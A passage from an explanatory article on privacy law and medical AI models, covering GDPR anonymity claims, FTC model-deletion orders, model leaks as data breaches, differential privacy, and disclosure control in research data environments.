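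- where the summaries came from, and whether any came from a data breach;
- which legal basis and Article 9 exception the seller relied on;
- whether an authority or court has found an infringement;
- what the seller has done to prevent leaks, such as filters or access limits the buyer can't remove.

A buyer should examine a model more closely when the risk to the patients in its training data is higher, so a text model trained on discharge summaries needs more scrutiny than a formula with five coefficients. Under the AI Act, the seller of a high-risk system must declare that the system complies with EU data protection law. An authority may take that declaration into account, but it isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

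A small hospital will struggle to investigate a large supplier. Its contract could instead require the supplier to disclose any investigation, report later erasures and replace the model if an authority orders its deletion. The contract wouldn't make unlawful processing lawful, but the hospital would still have a drafting tool after a deletion order.

#### The model was anonymous before anyone deployed it

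In the third scenario, the hospital trains unlawfully and then makes the model anonymous. If it can demonstrate that the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the unlawful training shouldn't affect later use. The GDPR does cover any new patient's chart that a doctor enters, but the earlier infringement doesn't make processing that chart unlawful. The authority can still act against the original training and the anonymisation, because both involved patients' data.

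### Does this reward unlawful collection?

One objection is that a company could take records without permission, train a model, anonymise it and keep the profits. Suppose the model earns the company €12 million, and the authority has a 50% chance of finding out and would then fine it €20 million. The expected fine is €10 million, so breaking the law is still profitable. If the company would also lose the €12 million when caught, the expected cost rises to 0.5 × (€20 million + €12 million) = €16 million, which is more than the model earns.

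If the chance of discovery were one in four, the expected cost would be only €8 million, even including lost profits. Deletion orders therefore deter companies only if authorities find a fair number of the unlawfully trained models, which is hard when the models leak no patient data.

One argument for the EDPB's rule is that the GDPR protects personal data, and a truly anonymous model no longer exposes anyone. The rule also gives a company that has broken the law a strong reason to remove the personal data its model has memorised. The standard for proving anonymity is high, and a text model trained on full discharge summaries would often fail to meet it. Patients can claim compensation for the original infringement if they show that it harmed them.

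The objection is still serious for small models. A company could fit a risk score to stolen records, easily show that the score is anonymous and sell it for years. The opinion lists erasing the model among the possible measures and allows measures against the original training in the third scenario. But it doesn't explain how an authority could justify erasing a model that contains no personal data, and a company would certainly contest such an order. An authority that wants to take away the company's profit would do better to set a fine larger than that profit.

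### Models the FTC has ordered companies to delete

In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete any algorithms that originated even partly from that data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement or model deletion. It is meant to remove the profit from using the data, so a company may have to give up a model even if nobody could extract personal data from the weights.

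#### Everalbum and WW

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had deceived users by saying it would not apply facial recognition unless they turned it on, when it had turned it on automatically for users outside three US states and the EU. The company also allegedly deceived users by promising to delete their photos if they closed their accounts, then keeping the photos.

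Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' photos and videos. It had 90 days to destroy the models, and in January 2022 it reported that it had done so, according to Mintz. Commissioner Rohit Chopra, quoted by the World Privacy Forum, said the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and criticised earlier settlements that had let companies keep such technology.

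The 2022 case against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, concerned data much closer to a medical record. WW's Kurbo app recorded the food, activity and weight of children as young as eight. The FTC relied on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting data from children under 13. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data unless parents had since agreed to let the company keep it.

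WW also had to destroy any "Affected Work Product", which includes models developed even partly with the children's data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). But *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) points out that the FTC had not alleged that WW trained any model on that data, so it is unclear whether the order led WW to destroy anything besides the data.

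#### Should one unlawful record doom a model?

These companies agreed to settle, so courts have hardly tested the remedy. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that the FTC's power to seek injunctions does not let it make companies hand over past profits. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that the FTC can still have models deleted, because deletion governs a company's future conduct and involves no payment. Margot Kaminski reviewed his work for Jotwell.

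Wilf-Townsend also objects that the orders impose a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company loses the whole model if it obtained any of the training data illegally. He would ask how much of the model's value comes from those data, how culpable the company was and whether another remedy, such as unlearning, would work. On that test, a model fine-tuned only on unlawfully obtained discharge summaries should probably be deleted. A general model trained on billions of web pages and a few hundred of those summaries could probably be kept, although patients might still need protection from what it had memorised.

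Kaminski argues that the test could bring back the problem of putting a price on lost privacy, because it involves estimating what each set of records contributed to a model. Model deletion is attractive partly because it avoids that problem. Lee objects that deletion can hurt others while barely affecting the company that broke the law. If 30 hospitals relied on the drafting tool, their doctors would lose it overnight, but the company might lose little if it had already sold the licences.

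#### Since 2022

The clearest later health case is the 2024 order against Cerebral, a telehealth company accused of passing patients' information to advertising platforms. Lee lists the order among those that include model deletion. The order also required Cerebral to tell third parties to delete data it had disclosed to them.

The FTC now seems less keen on ordering deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador called deletions "more extreme measures", though he said all options remained available. On the day he spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement did not require any deletion.

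Clarifai nevertheless deleted 3 million photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that the FTC had not accused the company of wrongdoing. The case suggests that publicity can sometimes lead a company to delete data and models when an order doesn't require it, but patients can't count on this.

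The FTC is still bringing cases over health data. In July 2026 it sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers for allegedly sharing patients' information with advertisers (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*). The company called the claims baseless.

Other countries have adopted the remedy too. According to Lee, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay in January 2025 to destroy a model that predicted which users were likely to run short of money. Two other companies had sent Alipay the data without proper consent from users.

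### When an output is a data breach

Suppose a doctor uses the hospital's drafting tool and it inserts the woman's name and treatment into another patient's note. Does the hospital have to report this as a breach, even though nobody hacked anything?

#### Under the GDPR

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, accidental or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. A hospital that emails a letter to the wrong patient has a data breach even if its email system works perfectly. A model that reveals one patient's details to the wrong reader has much the same effect, which is a reason to treat the disclosure as a breach of security even if the model worked as its developers built it.

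The hospital must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the woman if the risk to her is high. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would allow 96 hours and require notice to the authority only when the risk is high.

The deadline for reporting a breach starts only when the hospital is reasonably sure that one has happened, which may take some work. Text models invent plausible patients, so a doctor who sees a name in the output may assume that it is fictional. The hospital that trained the model can search its summaries for the text, but a hospital that bought the model has nothing to compare the text with and must ask the seller. Buyers should therefore make sure the contract requires the seller to check suspicious outputs quickly.

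#### Under HIPAA and the FTC's rule

Under HIPAA, a use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit is presumed to be a breach unless the hospital shows a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital must consider what the information was, who received it, whether anyone actually saw it and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. One exception covers employees who see PHI unintentionally and in good faith while doing their jobs, provided that it isn't improperly used or disclosed afterwards.

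The hospital must notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must tell HHS at the same time; it reports smaller breaches to HHS annually. A business associate must report breaches to the hospital. If a leak is discovered after the business associate has stopped working for the hospital, the patient may depend on whatever reporting duties survive in the contract between the two.

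For apps outside HIPAA, the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule also treats unauthorised disclosures as breaches. The rule still applies, although the commission has unanimously withdrawn a policy statement on the subject. Johnson (2026) reported the withdrawal on 9 September 2026 under the headline *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach*, which could suggest that the rule had ended. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* gives as one reason that the amended rule of 2024 had superseded the old guidance.

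| What happens | GDPR | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor at the training hospital sees the woman's details in a draft and deletes them | A breach the hospital must record, but perhaps not report | Probably not a breach, because of the good-faith exception |
| A doctor at another hospital accepts the draft, and that hospital's patient reads it online | Report to the authority, and tell her if the risk is high | Presumed a breach if the text is PHI, and hard to rebut once the patient has read it |
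| A stranger extracts her history from published weights | Report, and very likely tell her | If the weights held PHI, publishing them was already an unlawful disclosure |
| A diet app's chatbot shows one user's diagnosis to another | Report unless a risk is unlikely | HIPAA doesn't apply; notice under the FTC's rule if it covers the app |

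## Measures that limit what a model can reveal

The hospital can limit what its text model retains during training, or it can control what the finished model outputs and who may use it. An output filter may prevent accidental disclosures on the wards but does little to show that the model file is anonymous. Restricting access matters more under the GDPR, because the legal test depends on who could realistically obtain the data. But the EDPB warns in its draft anonymisation guidelines that technical, organisational and contractual limits on access are not enough by themselves.

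| Measure | Does it change what the weights retain? | Effect on the model's legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Yes, it limits each patient's influence | Strong evidence of anonymity if the limit is tight and covers the whole patient |
| Removing identifiers and duplicates | Partly | Helpful, but a distinctive history may remain |
| Early stopping | Sometimes | Weak evidence on its own |
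| Federated training | No | Very little |
| Training on synthetic records | Depends on how someone made the records | Depends on the same thing |
| Output filter | No | Makes leaks through queries less likely, but not extraction from the weights |
| Restricted access | No | Reduces the number of people and attacks to consider |

Under HIPAA, an expert who assesses whether the weights are de-identified could use much the same evidence.

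### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the outcome of training. Let *D* be the hospital's records, *D′* the same records without one patient's, and *M* the training procedure, which includes some randomness. The procedure satisfies pure differential privacy if, for every patient and every set *S* of possible models,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

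and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0, the patient's records make no difference at all, and larger values allow them more influence.

The EDPB's test for inferences also compares results with and without one person's record. Differential privacy sets a numerical upper limit on the difference between the two results. The hospital gets this limit for every patient from a single training run, without retraining the model 200,000 times.

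Suppose an observer examines the weights to decide whether a patient was in the training data. Bayes' rule turns the definition into a limit on what they can conclude:

odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before

If the observer starts with a belief of 50%, the odds are 1 to 1. At ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, a belief of 2.72 / 3.72, or about 73%. At ε = 8, they can rise to at most 2,981 to 1, a belief of about 99.97%.

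| Belief before seeing the model | Highest belief at ε = 1 | At ε = 5 | At ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 13% | 75% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% | 99.97% |

These limits hold even for an observer who has the weights and knows every other patient's record. Real attackers usually know less and infer less. An epsilon of 8 therefore makes 99.97% certainty mathematically possible, but doesn't mean that anyone will reach it.

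Differential privacy does not stop a model from learning general patterns, such as the link between genes and warfarin doses. This fits the EDPB's draft, which does not count guesses based on such patterns against a model's anonymity.

#### How developers build it into training

In ordinary training, an unusual summary can change the weights a great deal. The usual method of differentially private training prevents this in four steps:

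1. The software picks a random batch of patients and works out, for each one separately, how her text would change the weights.
2. It clips each patient's contribution, which means shrinking any that exceeds a fixed length *C*.
3. It adds up the clipped contributions and adds random noise in proportion to *C*.
4. It divides the total by the batch size and adjusts the weights.

In symbols, a weight *w* becomes

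*w* − η × (1/*B*) × (Σ clip(*g*ᵢ) + noise)

where *B* is the number of patients in the batch, *g*ᵢ is patient *i*'s contribution and η is the learning rate.

Suppose the batch has 1,000 patients, *C* is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The summary of the woman with the rare blood disorder would produce a change of length 5, so the software shrinks it to 1. After division by 1,000, her contribution is at most 0.001, which is no larger than the typical noise, so the noise mostly hides her history. If 400 patients' notes all link warfarin to blood tests, their combined contribution can reach 0.4, which is 400 times the noise, and the model can learn the pattern.

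Each training step gives the patient's record another chance to influence the weights, so epsilon grows as training continues. Software tracks the total, and the hospital can lower it by adding more noise or training for less time.

This method normally gives a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the definition. Delta has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of patients. For example, suppose a procedure published each of 200,000 patients' records with a probability of 1 in 200,000. It would satisfy the weaker definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/200,000, but it would expose one patient on average.

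#### Protecting the patient, not the admission

The definition refers to all of a patient's records, but software often treats each document as a separate person. Suppose a patient has had five admissions and the hospital protects each summary at ε = 1. Removing her means removing five summaries, each of which can change the probabilities by a factor of e. Together they can change them by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, so her guarantee is only ε = 5. An observer who starts out 50% sure that her records were used could become 99.3% sure, even though the hospital's documentation lists ε as 1.

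The hospital can avoid this by clipping all of a patient's summaries together. The software needs a way to identify which summaries belong to the same person. If the hospital deletes every patient code to protect privacy before training, it can no longer provide this protection.

Even a guarantee for each patient covers only that patient's own records. The woman's summary mentions her brother's disorder, so if he was also treated at the hospital, removing his records would leave that mention in place. A doctor whose name appears in 3,000 patients' summaries gets practically no protection, and the GDPR covers doctors' data too. The hospital still has to remove names before training.

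#### What it costs in accuracy

Noise distorts statistics most for small groups. Suppose the hospital publishes readmission rates at ε = 1 by adding noise to the number of patients who returned. The standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 patients. For 30,000 people with diabetes, that changes the rate by about 0.005 percentage points. But if two of five patients with a rare disorder returned, the true rate is 40%, and the published rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 68%.

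In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging* (2024), Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained models on 193,311 chest X-rays with and without differential privacy. The average AUROC for diagnosis fell from about 0.90 to 0.87 at an epsilon of about 8. Private training largely did not increase discrimination by age or sex, but accuracy appeared to fall more for difficult diagnoses and some subgroups.

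More encouragingly, Ziller and colleagues found in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024) that models trained with very large epsilons lost almost no accuracy, and attempts to reconstruct their training images failed. A hospital that can't accept the loss of accuracy from a strict guarantee may therefore still get some protection from a loose one. However, the mathematical guarantee would be very weak, and the hospital would be relying on the failure of the attacks that researchers had tried.

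Both studies covered images, so they don't show how much accuracy a model that drafts discharge summaries would lose. The hospital would have to measure this, with separate results for patients with rare diseases. If only one patient in the training data has a disorder, no procedure with a small epsilon can teach a model how to treat it, because the model has to be almost the same as one trained without her record. Patients with rare disorders may need this protection most, but it would also reduce accuracy most for other people with the same disorders.

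### Cleaner data and shorter training

Removing duplicates reduces memorisation because the model sees the repeated text less often. It works well for accidental copies, such as a summary exported twice, but software that looks only for exact matches will miss a paragraph that a doctor pasted into the next summary and then edited. Removing duplicates also doesn't protect the woman with the blood disorder if her history appears only once. Tonekaboni and colleagues warn that a larger or more varied dataset doesn't eliminate memorisation, so developers should test for leaks directly.

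They also report that models seem less likely to memorise examples seen early in training than those seen later. The hospital could train on its most unusual summaries first at no extra cost, but this wouldn't guarantee that the model forgets any particular patient's summary.

Early stopping means ending training before the model fits its records too closely, usually when the loss on patients outside the training data is lowest. Stibbe and colleagues' test with random labels suggests that this may not help much. Their model recovered training patients' labels about equally well at that point (AUROC 0.549) and when training ended much later (0.548). It recovered them less well at an early stage, but by then it had made only half of its eventual improvement in loss. Between the early stage and the point of lowest loss, the share of patients whose label the model clearly favoured, beyond what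 chance would explain, rose from 0.9% to 3.6%.

As the Yale results also suggest, a hospital that stops early enough to prevent memorisation may end up with a poor drafting tool.

### Federated training and synthetic records

In federated training, several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own computers and sends only the changes in the weights to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes and sends back a new version, and the cycle repeats. This avoids creating one large store of records that someone could steal, and it can make cooperation easier when a hospital is not allowed to send records elsewhere.

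On its own, federated training mainly changes who holds the records. The final model has still learned from all of them and can memorise them. The weight changes that hospitals send to the coordinator can also leak information. In many text models, each word has its own set of weights, and the software adjusts these only for words in the current batch. If a hospital sends the changes from a single summary, the coordinator may be able to work out which words the summary contained. Encryption can hide each hospital's changes until the coordinator has combined them, and differential privacy can limit each patient's effect on the result.

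Synthetic records describe invented patients. A developer trains one model, the generator, on real records and uses it to produce new ones with similar patterns. The hospital could then train its drafting tool on the synthetic summaries alone. This protects patients only if the generator has not memorised their records. The image generators that Dar and colleagues tested produced near-copies of real scans, and a second model trained on those copies could memorise them too.

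In *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) look at attacks on the generator to examine claims that synthetic data is anonymous. The EDPB takes a similar approach in its draft guidelines, which apply the No Inference criterion to synthetic data as well as to AI models.

Differential privacy helps here because its guarantee holds no matter what anyone does with the output. If the hospital trains the generator at ε = 1 for each patient, the same limit covers the synthetic summaries and any model trained only on them. The summaries would be less accurate for the same rare patients as before.

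### Filters and forms of release

Developers can filter a model's output and train the model to refuse requests for patients' data. Tonekaboni and colleagues call such measures supplementary, because the memorised text stays in the weights. Suppose a filter has a 99% chance of blocking each attempt to get the woman's history, independently of the other attempts. Someone who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

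The number of attempts depends on how the hospital or the company releases the model.

With internal use, the hospital can require staff to log in, record their prompts and withdraw the model if it leaks.

When users have query access, the company can limit how many prompts each user sends, watch for patterns that look like extraction, and hide the model's probabilities, which many membership inference attacks use. A limit of 50 drafts a day wouldn't trouble most doctors but would slow an attacker who needs 100,000. These controls become much weaker if anyone can open several accounts or the company lets users fine-tune the model.

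A company that makes a model's weights downloadable gives up all of these controls. After that, only measures taken before release protect the patients, so the company needs much stronger evidence about the weights.

### Checks before a model leaves a secure environment

Many researchers study patient records in a trusted research environment, also called a secure data environment. This is a protected system where approved users can analyse the records without receiving a copy. In NHS England's environment, researchers must submit every output for checking before they can download it. DARE UK, a research data infrastructure programme, calls this process disclosure control.

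Staff can check an ordinary table by reading it. If one row shows a single patient with a rare blood disorder and the cost of her treatment, they can refuse to release the table. They can't check a model with 8 billion weights this way. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* describes checking trained models as a specialist activity with many unresolved issues.

HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* sets out the procedure at a Scottish research data service. It consists of a risk assessment, which makes sure that the researchers understand the dangers and have prepared the right documents, and a technical review of the model. HIC can refuse to release a model.

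A technical review could start by checking whether the model file contains patient records. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training records, and a researcher might have saved the training table in the file, by mistake or on purpose. Staff could then run membership inference attacks, using patients whose records they had withheld from the researchers as the comparison group.

The hospitals and studies that own the data may find the results hard to judge. Dementias Platform UK's *Safeguarding Patient Privacy in AI Development* reports that data owners at a workshop felt they lacked the expertise to assess AI projects and wanted a way to quantify the risk. They thought simulated attacks gave enough assurance to release a model. The platform has since developed an AI Risk Index that takes account of the type of data, the type of model, the model's weaknesses and how researchers will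 share it.

*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework of 28 recommendations across six phases, from design to release, and assigns each to a role, such as the researcher or the operator of the environment. It sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do. A small risk-scoring model for common diseases would presumably need less checking than a text model trained on HIV clinic notes. For riskier models, the options include differential privacy, attack tests, a licence, and access through a secure query system.

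Some environments don't let researchers take models out. In December 2025, researchers could ask UK LLC, which links data from long-running British health studies, to let them bring a model in, but they could not take one out (UK LLC, 2025). Its later policy bans both (UK LLC, 2026), although UK LLC expects to relax the rule on bringing models in as it learns more about the risks. The export ban avoids a difficult technical judgement, but it also stops hospital wards from using models trained in UK LLC.

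Article 73 of *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which established the European Health Data Space, limits downloads to non-personal data. It doesn't specify how to test whether a model's weights qualify, so a health data access body will have to apply the GDPR's general standard. A company would be wise to agree on the tests with the access body before training starts.

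### The evidence for a claim of anonymity

EDPB Opinion 28/2024 provides a four-part list of evidence that a data protection authority may consider when a developer claims that a model is anonymous. The list is neither compulsory nor complete, and no item on it is decisive on its own.

The first is the model's design, which covers the choice of data sources, data preparation, the training method and any controls on outputs. The EDPB says it is crucial to check whether the developer used effective privacy-preserving techniques, such as differential privacy. It also mentions regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data.

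The second is an audit to confirm that the developer built the model as planned. It could include reports of code reviews and an analysis of why the chosen measures should work. An auditor might find that a programming error had switched off the clipping.

The third measure is attack testing. The EDPB names six kinds of attack: membership inference, attribute inference (working out a missing fact about a person), regurgitation of training text, exfiltration, model inversion and reconstruction. It stresses that passing a test is evidence of resistance to that attack only.

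The fourth is documentation, which should include a threat model describing who might attack the model and what they already know. It should also give figures on the likelihood of re-identification and record who ran the tests, when and how thoroughly.

For the hospital's model, the file might contain the following.

| Part of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Choice of records | Why the tool needs 200,000 summaries, and why the hospital left out those from its addiction unit |
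| Preparation | How it removed names, how many it missed in 1,000 summaries checked by hand, and what it did about copied text and very unusual cases |
| Training | The number of weights and passes, and epsilon and delta for each patient, or the reasons for not using differential privacy |
| Threat model | A clerk who knows a neighbour, a former husband with an old letter, a haematologist at another hospital, and a stranger with the weights |
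| Audit | A report by an engineer from outside the team, confirming that the code clipped all of a patient's summaries together |
| Attack tests | Results for the most exposed patients as well as the average, including everyone with a rare disease |
| Advice and assessment | The data protection impact assessment and the data protection officer's comments |
| Information for buyers | The remaining risks, the permitted uses and how to report a leak |

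The hospital can add a direct test of memorisation by inserting invented summaries, called canaries, before training. Suppose each one contains a random six-digit record number. Afterwards, the tester ranks all 1,000,000 possible numbers by how probable the model considers them in that summary. One common measure, exposure, is

log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(rank of the true number)

If the true number ranks first, the exposure is about 20 bits and the model has memorised it. If it ranks 500,000th, the exposure is 1 bit, about what chance would produce. Leaking a canary harms nobody because the patient doesn't exist. But a random number may be easier or harder to memorise than a real medical history, so canaries can't replace tests on real patients' records.

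If the threat model assumes that nobody outside the hospital has the weights, the hospital has to repeat the assessment before it sells them.

### Should regulators set a number?

No data protection authority appears to have set a maximum epsilon or attack success rate for trained models. The EDPB's opinion and draft guidelines include neither, and HIPAA doesn't put a number on "very small" risk. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act doesn't set privacy thresholds for memorisation, reconstruction or membership inference either.

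In the related field of clinical trial reports, the European Medicines Agency recommends a maximum re-identification risk of 0.09 for published reports, and Health Canada uses the same figure. This is about 1 in 11, so each patient should look the same as at least ten others in the data. With a numerical limit, a company can check before publication whether it has reduced the risk enough.

Uncertainty about the rules is a common complaint. The EDPB (2026) reported that participants at an event on anonymisation asked for clear and practical guidance. Euronews (2024) reported that, after the 2024 opinion, the technology industry group CCIA asked for more legal clarity, and a policy adviser at European Digital Rights warned that national authorities' wide discretion could lead to inconsistent enforcement. The two groups usually disagree about how strict the rules should be, but both would benefit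 from more predictable decisions. Hospitals could also compare developers' bids more easily if all developers had to meet the same standard.

The main objection to a fixed epsilon is that the same value can give very different levels of protection. An epsilon of 1 for each admission may amount to 5 for a patient admitted five times. At ε = 5, an employer who starts with a 0.1% suspicion about a patient can become at most 13% certain, but one who has seen a prescription and starts at 10% can reach 94%. A maximum attack success rate is a limit that a developer can meet by testing with a weak attack. Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that safeguards should depend on the model and its setting rather than on fixed technical requirements, but they also want clear, testable criteria for when a leak requires action.

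A fixed limit on ε could also be too strict or too loose. If regulators required ε = 1 for every medical model, developers might abandon tools for rare diseases, or train them with so much noise that they no longer worked. If regulators allowed ε = 50 instead, companies would advertise compliance with a limit that guarantees patients almost no privacy.

A threshold that works in only one direction would be better. Regulators could presume that a model is anonymous if its developer shows a low epsilon for each patient, a very small delta and an independent audit of the code. Other developers could still prove anonymity through tests and access controls. The EDPB's simplified approach to anonymisation is already similar, since data that pass it are anonymous, but data that fail it may still be anonymous too. Small hospitals would gain the most, because they can check a number in a supplier's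 audit report but can't run attacks on a model with billions of weights.
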